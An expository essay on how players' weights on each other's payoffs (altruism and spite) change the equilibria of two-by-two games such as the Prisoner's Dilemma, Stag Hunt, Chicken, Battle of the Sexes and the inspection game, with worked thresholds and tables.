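*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* calls a player who cooperates only with cooperators a "conditional cooperator", and one who cooperates only with defectors a "conditional defector". It simulates a population playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player can see the other's weight, and players who earn more material payoff leave more offspring, who inherit their weights. In the simulations, cooperation evolved only when R was above 4, where the actions become complements and conditional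 cooperators become possible. These players cooperate with altruists but not with the selfish, so altruism raises a player's material payoff. Conditional defectors, who do the opposite, did not take hold.

For games like B, Hashidate instead reports that players cooperate when the weight is low and defect when it is high. This cannot be right, because players with a weight of zero are selfish, and defecting in Game B earns 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Players actually defect when the weight is low and cooperate when it is high. In the range in between, mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria.

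Raising the temptation T raises the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator but lowers the threshold for cooperating with a defector, because the defector gains more from that cooperation. If T in Game A rises from 5 to 6, the threshold against a cooperator rises from 2/3 to 1, while the threshold against a defector falls from 1/4 to 1/5. Raising the reward R affects only the threshold against a cooperator. Hashidate discusses an experiment with T = 7, P = 2 and S = 1, in which R took the values 3, 4, 5 and 6. The thresholds against a cooperator are 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/5 respectively, while the threshold against a defector is always 1/5.

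### The donation game and Hamilton's rule

The two thresholds are equal in the last of those four games. The simplest game with this property is the *donation game*, in which each player can give up c to give the other player a larger benefit b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, so both thresholds are c/b.

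In a donation game, each player can give up c to give the other b. The only equilibrium is mutual defection when λ, the weight each player puts on the other's payoff, is below c/b, and mutual cooperation when λ is above c/b. At exactly c/b, both players are indifferent whatever the other does, so every outcome is an equilibrium. No range of weights makes the game resemble Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Game A becomes a donation game if R rises from 3 to 4, since each player can then give up 1 to give the other 4, on top of a fixed payoff of 1.

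Biologists know the condition λ > c/b as *Hamilton's rule*, after William Hamilton, who proposed in 1964 that natural selection favours an altruistic gene when

r > c/b,

where r is the relatedness between the helper and the animal it helps. Roughly, r is the extra chance, compared with a random member of the population, that the recipient carries the same gene. Full siblings usually have a relatedness of 1/2, so the rule favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. According to *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (2014), the practice of adding a multiple of the other player's payoff to model relatedness goes back to a suggestion Hamilton made in 1971. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* describes the same jump in biological terms. When r times b exceeds c, a Prisoner's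 Dilemma becomes a *Harmony game*, in which cooperation is dominant.

Relatedness and the weight λ are interchangeable in the donation game, but not in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Relatives tend to carry the same genes and therefore make the same choice, whereas in the linear model one player can switch while the other's action stays fixed. Suppose almost every animal in a population playing Game A defects and earns about 1. A rare cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and so earns about 3r, which is more than 1 if r > 1/3. If almost every animal cooperates and earns about 3, a rare defector meets another defector with probability r and earns about r + 5(1 − r), which is less than 3 if r > 1/2. The thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2 for relatedness, compared with 1/4 and 2/3 for λ.

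*On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* shows that the linear model's thresholds apply again if different genes control the two animals' choices, as can happen when one exploited the other in the previous round. When relatedness is between the thresholds, selection in Game A then tends to produce one role that cooperates and one that defects. With payoffs (6, 5, 2, 0), which make the actions complements, either both roles end up cooperating or both end up defecting. These are the same pure equilibria as in the linear model.

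### What full altruism does to a Prisoner's Dilemma

At λ = 1 both players maximise the total payoff, so only three numbers matter. The total is 2R if both cooperate, T + S if only one does, and 2P if neither does. Cooperating with a cooperator is best if 2R > T + S, and cooperating with a defector is best if T + S > 2P. Cooperation is therefore dominant if

2P < T + S < 2R.

Games A and B both meet this condition, because T + S is 5 in each, which lies between 2 and 6 in Game A and between 4 and 8 in Game B.

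Suppose instead that the payoffs are (5, 4, 3, 0). Two defectors get 6 in total. If one of them switched to cooperating, the total would fall to 5, so neither full altruist would switch. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation, with a total of 8, is also one. To switch from mutual defection, a player would have to be willing to give up 3 units for the other to gain 2, which takes a weight of 3/2.

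With payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (8, 3, 1, 0), the players' total is 8 if one defects and the other cooperates, but only 6 if both cooperate. Two full altruists then have two pure equilibria, in which one cooperates and the other defects. The stricter definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which adds 2R > T + S, rules out such games. It still allows games in which two full altruists can both defect in equilibrium, because it doesn't require T + S > 2P.

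Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure how much concern for the total a game needs. They give each player an extra payoff equal to α times the total and look for the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total becomes a pure equilibrium. A player then maximises

a + α(a + b) = (1 + α)a + αb,

which is the linear model with λ = α/(1 + α). The "selfishness level" is 2 for Game A and 1/3 for Game B, corresponding to weights of 2/3 and 1/4. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same definition but calls the measure an "altruism level". A low number can be misleading, because the measure ignores any worse equilibria that remain. In Game B, a weight of 1/4 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one until the weight reaches 2/3.

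### Chicken and the Stag Hunt

In a game of Chicken with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 0, 1), cooperating means swerving. If the other driver swerves, swerving instead of going straight lowers a driver's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the threshold is 1/2. If the other driver goes straight, swerving raises the driver's own payoff by 1 and the other's by 4, so the threshold is −1/4.

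When the weight on the other driver's payoff is between −1/4 and 1/2, Chicken keeps its usual pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't. Above 1/2, swerving is dominant. Below −1/4, holding straight is dominant, so both drivers crash, and the transformed game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mild spite is enough to cause the crash because a driver who swerves while the other holds straight gets only 1 and gives the other 4, whereas both get 0 in a crash.

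Altruism and spite have less even effects in the Stag Hunt. Take (T, R, P, S) = (3, 4, 2, 0), where cooperating means hunting stag. Two selfish hunters have a good equilibrium, where both hunt stag and get 4 each, and a bad one, where both hunt hare and get 2 each. A hunter who switches from stag to hare while the partner hunts stag loses 1, but the partner loses 4. If the hunter's weight on the partner's payoff is below −1/4, switching is worthwhile and the good equilibrium disappears.

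Altruism, however, does not remove the bad equilibrium at any weight up to 1. A hunter who goes after the stag while the partner hunts hare loses 2, and the partner gains only 1, perhaps because there is less competition for hares. The threshold is therefore 2, which means the hunter would have to value the partner's payoff twice as much as their own. In many versions of the story, a hare hunter catches the same amount whatever the other hunter does, so T = P. The partner then gains nothing when the hunter goes after the stag alone, so no amount of altruism would make the hunter switch.

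This is not true of every Stag Hunt. In the earlier example, with payoffs (3, 5, 1, 0), a player who switches to stag while the partner hunts hare lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Altruists with a weight above 1/2 therefore have only the good equilibrium, in which both hunt stag. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection survives full altruism only when T + S is at most 2P.

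Even where the bad equilibrium survives, altruism may make it less likely that players end up there. Suppose a hunter has no idea what the partner will do and treats both actions as equally likely. Game theorists call an equilibrium *risk dominant* if its action is the best reply to such a partner. Averaging the two cases gives a threshold of

(T − R + P − S)/(T + R − P − S),

which Hashidate also derives. It is 1/5 in the Stag Hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0). A selfish hunter who is unsure about the partner should therefore hunt hare, while one with a weight above 1/5 should hunt stag. In Game B the same formula gives 3/7, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at 1/4, becomes the risk-dominant one at 3/7, and becomes the only one at 2/3.

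### Battle of the Sexes

Battle of the Sexes needs its own calculation because its players prefer to meet at different concerts. If player 2 is at the Stravinsky concert, player 1 gains 1 by going there instead of to Bach, and player 2 gains 2, so the threshold is −1/2. If player 2 is at the Bach concert, player 1 gains 2 by going there instead of to Stravinsky, and player 2 gains 1, so the threshold is −2. The same numbers apply to player 2 with the concerts swapped.

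Altruism therefore leaves both pure equilibria in place. At λ = 1 each player values both meetings at 3, so they no longer disagree about where to go, but each still has to guess where the other is going.

When λ is between −1 and −1/2, each player would rather be alone than join the other at the other's favourite concert, because getting 1 doesn't make up for the other getting 2. Choosing their own favourite becomes dominant for each player, so player 1 goes to Bach, player 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

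*Mapping Power Relations* (2025) studies a version with payoffs of 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, for which the thresholds are −2/3 and −3/2. When both players' weights lie between these numbers, each player's own favourite is dominant, so they never meet. The paper plots preferences on a plane and argues that a model with only a few pure types cannot capture every case. This range is an example, because only a blend of selfishness and spite produces this result. Purely selfish players have two equilibria in which they meet, and players who care only about harming each other have two in which they don't.

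The next table lists the pure equilibria of all these games as the players' shared weight rises from −1 to 1.

| Game | (T, R, P, S) | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | 5, 3, 1, 0 | both defect; above 1/4, one cooperates and the other defects; above 2/3, both cooperate |
| Game B | 5, 4, 2, 0 | both defect; above 1/4, both cooperate or both defect; above 2/3, both cooperate |
| Donation game | b, b − c, 0, −c | both defect; above c/b, both cooperate |
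| Chicken | 4, 3, 0, 1 | both defect; above −1/4, one cooperates and the other defects; above 1/2, both cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 3, 4, 2, 0 | both defect; above −1/4, both cooperate or both defect |
| Battle of the Sexes | does not apply | each goes to their own favourite; above −1/2, both meet at either concert |

### A map of the symmetric games

We can show all the symmetric results on one map. Adding the same number to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, doesn't change the thresholds, so we can rescale any symmetric game with R > P to have R = 1 and P = 0. Only T and S still vary, so each game is a point on a plane with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical axis.

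The vertical line T = 1 and the horizontal line S = 0 divide the plane into four regions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is at the lower right, where T is above 1 and S is below 0. Chicken is at the upper right, the Stag Hunt is at the lower left, and the Harmony game is at the upper left.

A shared weight moves a game across this map. The transformed payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection are 1 + λ and 0, so dividing everything by 1 + λ returns them to 1 and 0. The other two payoffs become

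T′ = (T + λS)/(1 + λ) and S′ = (S + λT)/(1 + λ).

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* uses the same rescaling for relatedness. T′ + S′ always equals T + S, so the game moves along a straight line that slopes downward. Altruism moves it towards the diagonal T = S, which it reaches at λ = 1.

| Game | Position at λ = 0 (T, S) | Position at λ = 1 (T, S) | Regions along the way |
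|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2, −1/2 | 3/4, 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Harmony |
| Game B | 3/2, −1 | 1/4, 1/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Harmony |
| Chicken | 4/3, 1/3 | 5/6, 5/6 | Chicken, Harmony |
| Stag Hunt | 1/2, −1 | −1/4, −1/4 | Stag Hunt |

Games A and B start in the same region but pass on opposite sides of the point (1, 0), where all four regions meet. Donation games lie on the line T + S = 1, which passes through that point, so they go directly from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony.

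Spite, unlike altruism, moves a game away from the diagonal. If T > S, meaning that a lone defector does better than the cooperator they exploit, the game moves down and to the right and always enters the Prisoner's Dilemma region before λ reaches −1. Enough shared spite therefore makes defection dominant in any symmetric game with T > S.

Szabó and Szolnoki (2012), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, use the same plane but keep each game's position fixed and rotate the boundaries. As the weight λ rises from 0 to 1, the line T = 1 rotates about (1, 1) and the line S = 0 rotates about (0, 0). At λ = 1 they become the parallel lines T + S = 2 and T + S = 0, and cooperation is dominant between them.

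Szabó and Szolnoki call players with λ = 1 "fraternal" because they act as if they shared their income equally. They simulated players on a square grid, each playing against their four nearest neighbours. Occasionally, a randomly chosen player reconsidered their action and usually chose the better one. When mistakes were rare, fraternal players reached the highest possible total payoff in every game on the map. They all cooperated if T + S was below 2, and settled into a chessboard pattern of cooperators and defectors if it was above 2.

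This goes further than the result for a single pair, since two fraternal players can be stuck in mutual defection if T + S is below 0. On the grid, players can escape because occasional mistakes and contact between neighbouring groups let cooperation spread. A player on the border between cooperators and defectors often has two neighbours of each kind and therefore chooses the risk-dominant action, which for fraternal players is always cooperation when R > P.

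They also found that too much altruism can leave both players worse off. At the far end of their scale, players care only about the other's payoff, which has the same effect as swapping T and S. Suppose an action gives a player 2 units and takes 1 from the other player. If both take it, each gets 1. Selfish and fraternal players take it, but players who value the other's payoff more than twice as much as their own refuse, and both get nothing. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the "lovers' dilemma" and compare it to O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", in which a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair.

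### Sadism, egoism and altruism

Two discussion papers from the University of Bayreuth put altruism and spite on a single scale with definite ends. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *When Reciprocity is not Enough*, assume that a player maximises

(1 − |w|)a + wb,

where w runs from −1 for a "pure sadist", who cares only about harming the other player, through 0 for an egoist, to 1 for a "pure altruist", who cares only about helping. For an altruist this is the weighted average described earlier, and in general λ = w/(1 − |w|). A w of 1/2 is therefore full altruism, λ = 1, and the ends of the scale correspond to infinite weights.

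Baumann and Baumann wrote a program that finds the values of w at which each pure outcome is an equilibrium. Their results for three games match the threshold formulas.

| Game | (T, R, P, S) | Thresholds against a defector and a cooperator, as w | The same as λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/5, 2/5 | 1/4, 2/3 |
| Another Prisoner's Dilemma | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1/6, 1/3 | 1/5, 1/2 |
| Chicken | 2, 1, −2, 0 | −1/3, 1/2 | −1/2, 1 |

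They observe that changing the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma moves the boundaries but leaves the structure the same. This is true of their two examples because the actions are strategic substitutes in both. Game B has a different structure, with both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria in the middle range.

Baumann (2025) proves in *Analysis of the Sadism-Egoism-Altruism Model and Comparison of it to Related Models* that every outcome of every two-by-two game is an equilibrium for some pair of weights. This holds because each player's action leaves the other player better off than the alternative would, worse off, or equally well off. A pure altruist would choose the action in the first case, a pure sadist would in the second, and either would be willing to in the third.

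Some pair of weights will fit any outcome, so the theorem makes it too easy to explain behaviour after the fact. Such explanations should be judged by whether the weights are believable, and Baumann likewise treats the range of weights as the informative part. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0), one player hunts stag and the other hare only if the stag hunter has a weight of at least 2 and the hare hunter has a weight of at most −1/4.

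The theorem also fails when a player has more than two actions. In Baumann's example, only player 1 has a choice, and the possible payoffs to players 1 and 2 are (9, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 9). Player 1 never chooses the equal split, preferring (9, 2) when the weight is below 1 and (2, 9) when it is above 1. At exactly 1, those two tie with a total of 11, compared with 10 for the equal split.

Baumann also shows that when both players are fully altruistic (λ = 1), an outcome with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the total by switching actions.

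Baumann and Baumann developed the model to explain *antisocial punishment*, in which people pay to punish someone who has cooperated. Experimenters have observed this in games where players contribute to a common fund. Baumann and Baumann add a second stage to Game A, in which each player may pay 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 10. A selfish player never pays, but a player with a weight below −1/10 always does.

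When players can punish each other after the first stage, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate and player 1 then punishes player 2 anyway. Player 2 would punish player 1 only for defecting. In this equilibrium, player 1's weight on the other's payoff must be between −2 and −1/10, and player 2's must be at least 2/3. Player 1 is spiteful enough to enjoy punishing, but cooperates at first to avoid being punished. Player 2 will be punished either way, and so cooperates only out of altruism.

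The model can't explain two players who both cooperate and then punish each other regardless. Only spiteful players would punish a cooperator. But spiteful players who will be punished whatever they do have no reason to cooperate in the first stage, because defecting raises their own payoff by 2 and lowers the other player's by 3.

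## Why does one player's altruism change how the other player mixes?

Pure equilibria change only when a weight crosses a threshold. Mixed equilibria move gradually as the weights change, and each player's weight affects only the other player's probabilities.

The inspection game shows why. An employer decides whether to inspect, and at the same time a worker decides whether to work or shirk. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard version. Suppose working costs the worker 1 and earns the employer 4, the wage is 2, and an inspection costs the employer 0.5. The employer pays the wage unless an inspection catches the worker shirking.

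| Employer, worker | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 1.5, 1 | −0.5, 0 |
| **Don't inspect** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |

If both players are selfish, the employer wants to inspect only if the worker shirks, and the worker wants to work only if the employer inspects. Their best replies therefore form a cycle, and the only equilibrium is mixed. The worker gets 1 from working, and gets 2 from shirking without an inspection but 0 with one. The worker is therefore indifferent when the employer inspects half the time. Inspecting lowers the employer's payoff by 0.5 if the worker is working and raises it by 1.5 if the worker is shirking, so the employer is indifferent when the worker works three quarters of the time.

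### A kinder worker and a kinder employer

Now suppose the worker puts a weight of μ on the employer's payoff. Under inspection, working instead of shirking gains the worker 1 and the employer 2, so it is worth 1 + 2μ to the worker. Without inspection, it costs the worker 1 and gains the employer 4, so it is worth −1 + 4μ. If the employer inspects with probability p, the worker is indifferent when

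p(1 + 2μ) + (1 − p)(−1 + 4μ) = 0,

which gives

p = (1 − 4μ)/(2 − 2μ).

With μ = 1/8, the employer inspects 2/7 of the time instead of half. But the worker still works three quarters of the time, because the employer's payoffs haven't changed and that rate still leaves the employer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If the worker worked more often, the employer would stop inspecting, and the worker would then prefer to shirk.

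The inspection rate reaches zero at μ = 1/4. Above that, working is dominant for the worker, and the only equilibrium is the pure one in which the worker works and the employer doesn't inspect. The working rate stays at 3/4 as μ rises towards 1/4, then jumps to 1. At exactly 1/4, every working rate from 3/4 to 1 is part of an equilibrium.

An employer's kindness has a less welcome effect. Let λ be the employer's weight on the worker's payoff. Catching a shirker saves the employer 1.5 but costs the worker 2, so it is worth 1.5 − 2λ to the employer. Inspecting someone who is working still costs the employer 0.5 and makes no difference to the worker. The employer is indifferent when the worker works with probability

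q = (1.5 − 2λ)/(2 − 2λ).

A kind employer is reluctant to catch a shirker, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the worker is more likely to shirk. At λ = 1/2, the worker works only half the time. Above λ = 3/4, the employer would rather pay a shirker than catch one, so the employer never inspects and a selfish worker never works. A worker works more often for a spiteful employer, because withholding a shirker's wage gives the employer an extra reason to inspect.

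The next table gives both effects. Each column assumes that the other player is selfish.

| Weight | Chance of inspection if the worker has this weight | Chance of working if the employer has this weight |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| −1/4 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/8 | 2/7 | 5/7 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Below μ = −1/2, the worker is spiteful enough to shirk even under inspection, and a selfish employer always inspects.

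A bonus can have the same effect as kindness. Standard theory predicts that bonuses for people who comply with a rule encourage others to break it (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014, *Encouraging Compliance*). If the inspector pays the bonus, inspecting becomes less attractive, as it does for a kind employer.

### Penalties and the people who enforce them

The best-known application of this logic is to crime. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) argues that heavier penalties change the criminal's payoffs and therefore how often the police enforce the law, but don't reduce the equilibrium rate of crime. Tsebelis calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat an opponent who responds to one's choices as if they didn't.

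This result depends on the enforcer being selfish. Suppose that a worker caught shirking must also pay a fine of 1, which doesn't go to the employer. If both players are selfish, the inspection rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the working rate stays at 3/4, as Tsebelis's argument implies. But an employer who cares about the worker also cares about the fine. Catching a shirker is now worth 1.5 − 3λ to the employer, and the working rate becomes

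q = (1.5 − 3λ)/(2 − 3λ).

With λ = 1/4, the fine lowers the working rate from 2/3 to 3/5, because an altruistic employer is even less willing to catch a worker who will suffer more. With λ = −1/4, the fine raises the rate from 4/5 to 9/11. Heavier penalties can therefore increase or reduce wrongdoing, depending on whether the enforcer is altruistic or spiteful.

### The general formula

The same steps work for any two-by-two game. Let g₁ be what player 1 gains in the transformed game by choosing the first action instead of the second when player 2 chooses their first action, and let g₂ be the gain when player 2 chooses their second. Each is the own effect plus λ₁ times the effect on the other. If one gain is positive and the other negative, player 1 is indifferent when player 2 chooses their first action with probability

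g₂/(g₂ − g₁).

This formula does not include player 2's weight. A mixed equilibrium exists when both players' gains change sign in this way, and each player's probabilities then depend only on the other player's payoffs and weight.

*An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies* illustrates the same point with selfish tennis players. Changing one of the receiver's payoffs to 90 leaves the receiver's probability at 0.4, because that probability still makes the server indifferent.

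In a symmetric game, the formula gives a probability of cooperating of

[P − S − λ(T − P)] / [(1 + λ)(R + P − T − S)],

where λ is the *other* player's weight. If both players have the same weight, this comes to

(4λ − 1)/(1 + λ) in Game A and (2 − 3λ)/(1 + λ) in Game B.

Both mixtures exist only when λ is between 1/4 and 2/3. As λ increases across that range, the probability of cooperating rises from 0 to 1 in Game A but falls from 1 to 0 in Game B. Hashidate proves that the direction depends on whether greed, T − R, is greater than fear, P − S.

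### Tipping points

The opponent's weight affects a player's best reply only by changing what the opponent is likely to do. However, the formula for Game B seems to imply that altruism makes people cooperate less, and Hashidate interprets it this way, writing that when fear exceeds greed, a more altruistic opponent makes cooperation less attractive.

The probability is better interpreted as a tipping point. If player 1 in Game B has a weight of 1/2, the formula gives 1/3, so player 1 should cooperate if player 2 is more than 1/3 likely to cooperate, and defect if player 2 is less likely than that. With a weight of 0.3, player 1 would need to be about 85% sure that player 2 will cooperate. The probability falls as the weight rises because a more altruistic player needs less assurance.

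In Game A, where the actions are strategic substitutes, a player should cooperate when the other's chance of cooperating is below the threshold in the formula. This threshold rises with λ, so an altruist will cooperate even with someone who is fairly likely to do the same. In both games, then, altruism widens the range of probabilities at which a player cooperates, by raising the upper limit in Game A and lowering the lower limit in Game B.

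The table shows how likely the other player must be to cooperate for a player to be indifferent between the two actions. For the Stag Hunt, with payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0), the formula gives (2 − λ)/(3 + 3λ).

| Player's weight | Game A: cooperate below | Game B: cooperate above | Stag Hunt: cooperate above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/4 | always defect | always defect | 1 |
| 0 | always defect | always defect | 2/3 |
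| 1/5 | always defect | always defect | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 7/15 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 4/15 |
| 1 | always cooperate | always cooperate | 1/6 |

The effects of changing the material payoffs are also easy to misread. In Game B with a weight of 1/2, raising the reward R from 4 to 4.5 lowers the mixed equilibrium's chance of cooperation from 1/3 to 2/9, and raising the punishment payoff P from 2 to 2.5 increases it to 5/9. The higher P makes cooperation harder to sustain, because a player now needs to be 5/9 sure that the other will cooperate, up from 1/3. Hashidate takes the effect of P to mean that cooperation becomes easier to sustain, but this conflicts with Hashidate's own later result that, whatever a player believes about the other, the weight needed for cooperation rises with P and falls with R.

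### Risk dominance

The tipping point also determines which action is risk dominant. The risk-dominant action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action, so hunting stag is risk dominant when the tipping point is below 1/2. In the Stag Hunt above, the tipping point falls from 2/3 for a selfish hunter to 1/2 at λ = 1/5, the threshold given earlier.

No pure equilibrium appears or disappears at λ = 1/5, but the amount of trust each one requires changes. A fully altruistic hunter will hunt stag if they think the probability that their partner will do so is above 1/6. Two such hunters will still hunt hare if each is sure the other will.

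Spite has the opposite effect. At λ = −1/10, a hunter needs to be 7/9 sure that the partner will cooperate, and at λ = −1/4 only certainty is enough. Mild spite can therefore make cooperation much harder to reach even when it is far too weak to remove the cooperative equilibrium.

Mutual defection is the risk-dominant equilibrium in only some versions of the Stag Hunt, though *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* describes it as the risk-dominant equilibrium of the game. With the paper's payoffs of R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, defection is risk dominant for selfish players only if T is above 2. In the earlier example with payoffs (3, 5, 1, 0), the tipping point for a selfish hunter is 1/3, so hunting stag is risk dominant even without altruism.

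### Altruistic duality

*Altruistic Duality in Evolutionary Game Theory* proves that, in the mixed equilibrium of a symmetric game, two players who each put a weight of λ on the other's payoff get the same average material payoff as two players who each use a weight of 1/λ. For example, two people who value each other's payoff at half their own do as well as two who value it at twice their own.

Battle of the Sexes gives an example. In the mixed equilibrium, each player insists on their own favourite concert with probability

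(2 + λ)/(3 + 3λ).

Each player insists with probability 5/9 when λ = 1/2 and 4/9 when λ = 2. The players meet only if one insists and the other gives way, which has probability 2 × 5/9 × 4/9 = 40/81 in both cases. When they fail to meet, the less altruistic pair have more often both insisted, and the more altruistic pair have more often both given way.

The proof uses the indifference of players in a mixed equilibrium between all their strategies. Let v be the average material payoff of two players with weight λ, and w that of two players with weight 1/λ. Suppose a player using the mixture for λ meets one using the mixture for 1/λ, and let their average material payoffs be c and d, respectively.

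A player with weight λ, facing the mixture for λ, loses nothing in the transformed game by switching to the mixture for 1/λ. Before the switch, the transformed payoff is (1 + λ)v. Afterwards it is d + λc, so

(1 + λ)v = d + λc.

The same argument for a player with weight 1/λ, facing the mixture for 1/λ, gives

(1 + 1/λ)w = c + d/λ.

Multiplying this by λ gives (1 + λ)w = λc + d, so v and w are equal.

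Because weights on either side of 1 pair up in this way, the average material payoff has a peak or a trough at λ = 1, unless it is constant. It has a peak in the paper's main example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (5, 1, 0, −2). Two full altruists each cooperate three quarters of the time and get 9/8 on average, more than the 1 they would each get if both always cooperated. This is possible because a defector and a cooperator together get 3, more than the total of 2 for two cooperators.

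The duality holds only if both mixtures exist. In Game A, players mix when λ is between 1/4 and 2/3. The matching weights are between 3/2 and 4, where cooperation is dominant, so the duality never holds in Game A.

### Do these mixtures predict behaviour?

The textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* introduces mixed equilibria through "stochastic steady states", which are patterns of random behaviour that persist once established. Whether players ever reach one depends on the game.

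In Game B and the Stag Hunt, players almost certainly won't settle at the mixed equilibrium. If slightly more people cooperate than the tipping point requires, cooperating becomes the better choice, so still more people cooperate. If slightly fewer do, cooperation collapses. *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements* proves that this instability holds for a broad class of learning processes. The mixed equilibrium marks the boundary between the starting points that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection, but it is a poor forecast of how often people cooperate. McLennan, an economist, writes that the profession generally rejects unstable equilibria, such as the mixed equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, shared altruism can lower the players' total material payoff only if the equilibria are unstable.

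For Chicken and the altruistic version of Game A, Powers and colleagues find that the mixture is stable when all players come from a single population, but unstable when each role has its own population. In Game A with a weight of 1/2, a single population would settle with two thirds of its members cooperating, since defecting does better whenever more than that cooperate. With separate populations, one would end up cooperating and the other defecting.

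The mixed equilibrium can be badly misleading when the players have distinct roles. In the Chicken game with payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1), suppose only driver 1 is altruistic. In the mixed equilibrium, driver 2 swerves with probability (1 + 4λ₁)/(2 + 2λ₁), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as driver 1's weight rises from 0 to 1/2. So a selfish driver gives way more often to a kinder opponent. Once λ₁ passes 1/2, driver 1 always swerves, and driver 2 switches from always swerving to never swerving. More plausibly, driver 2 would exploit driver 1's kindness all along, as in the pure equilibrium where driver 1 swerves and driver 2 doesn't.

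The choice between pure and mixed equilibria also affects models of how altruism evolves. In the simulations of Chicken in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, players used the mixed equilibrium whenever there was one, and they evolved to be just altruistic enough to always cooperate. When players used a pure equilibrium instead, they evolved so that one cooperated and the other defected.

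*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens who may commit crimes and inspectors who may check on them, all of whom imitate more successful peers. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection rise and fall in an endless cycle, but their averages over a cycle equal the probabilities in the game's mixed equilibrium.

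In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle and one behaviour takes over in each group. With 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime usually died out when the penalty was either very heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, but often took over at penalties in between. So the size of the penalty mattered, although it has no effect on the crime rate in the mixed equilibrium. A worker's altruism changes the same incentives as a penalty, so it might also affect how much people work in a small population.

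Experiments give mixed support. In Nosenzo and colleagues' basic inspection game, the equilibrium rates of inspection and shirking were both 75%, but employers inspected 70% of the time and workers shirked only 46% of the time.

In 1973, the game theorist John Harsanyi showed that people who never randomise can still produce a mixed equilibrium if they differ slightly in ways that others can't see. Suppose workers' altruism weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and a selfish employer can't tell the workers apart. In equilibrium, the employer inspects about 42% of the time. The quarter of workers with weights below 0.05 shirk, and the rest work. If every worker's weight then rises by 0.1, the employer inspects only about 24% of the time, and the least altruistic quarter still shirk. More altruistic workers work more than their colleagues, but raising everyone's altruism by the same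 amount reduces inspections without changing the share who work.

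## Can shared altruism leave both players worse off, and can shared spite help them?

*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts, 2006) shows that two players who care about each other equally may do worse than two selfish players. In one of its examples, two students each decide whether to study.

| Two students | Student 2 studies | Student 2 doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Student 1 studies** | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
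| **Student 1 doesn't study** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A student who studies always gets 2. A student who doesn't study gets 0 if the other doesn't either and −4 if the other does, perhaps because the teacher grades them against each other. Studying is therefore the dominant strategy for selfish students, so both study and each gets 2.

Now suppose that neither student is studying and each puts a weight of λ on the other's payoff. A student who starts to study raises their own payoff by 2 but lowers the other's by 4, so they value the switch at 2 − 4λ. When λ is above 1/2, this value is negative, and neither student wants to start. "Neither studies" then becomes an equilibrium, and both students get 0.

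"Both study" is still an equilibrium, so altruism has created a coordination problem that selfish students didn't have. The problem isn't very hard, because even with λ = 1, a student should study if the other is more than 1/4 likely to do so. But if each is fairly sure that the other won't study, altruism will lead both of them not to study.

They could do even worse. An action is *rationalisable* if a player could choose it after thinking through what the other might reasonably do, without knowing which equilibrium the other has in mind. When λ is above 1/2, both actions are rationalisable, so one student may study while the other doesn't. Their total is then −2, compared with 4 for two selfish students. Corts considers both the rationalisable outcomes and the best Nash equilibrium, and how we judge altruism depends on which we use. In this example, altruism makes the worst rationalisable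 outcome much worse but leaves the best equilibrium unchanged.

If studying counts as cooperation, the bad equilibrium can exist at some weight below 1 only if T + S < 2P. This is also the condition under which mutual defection remains an equilibrium under full altruism in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma were already defecting, while the selfish students were studying.

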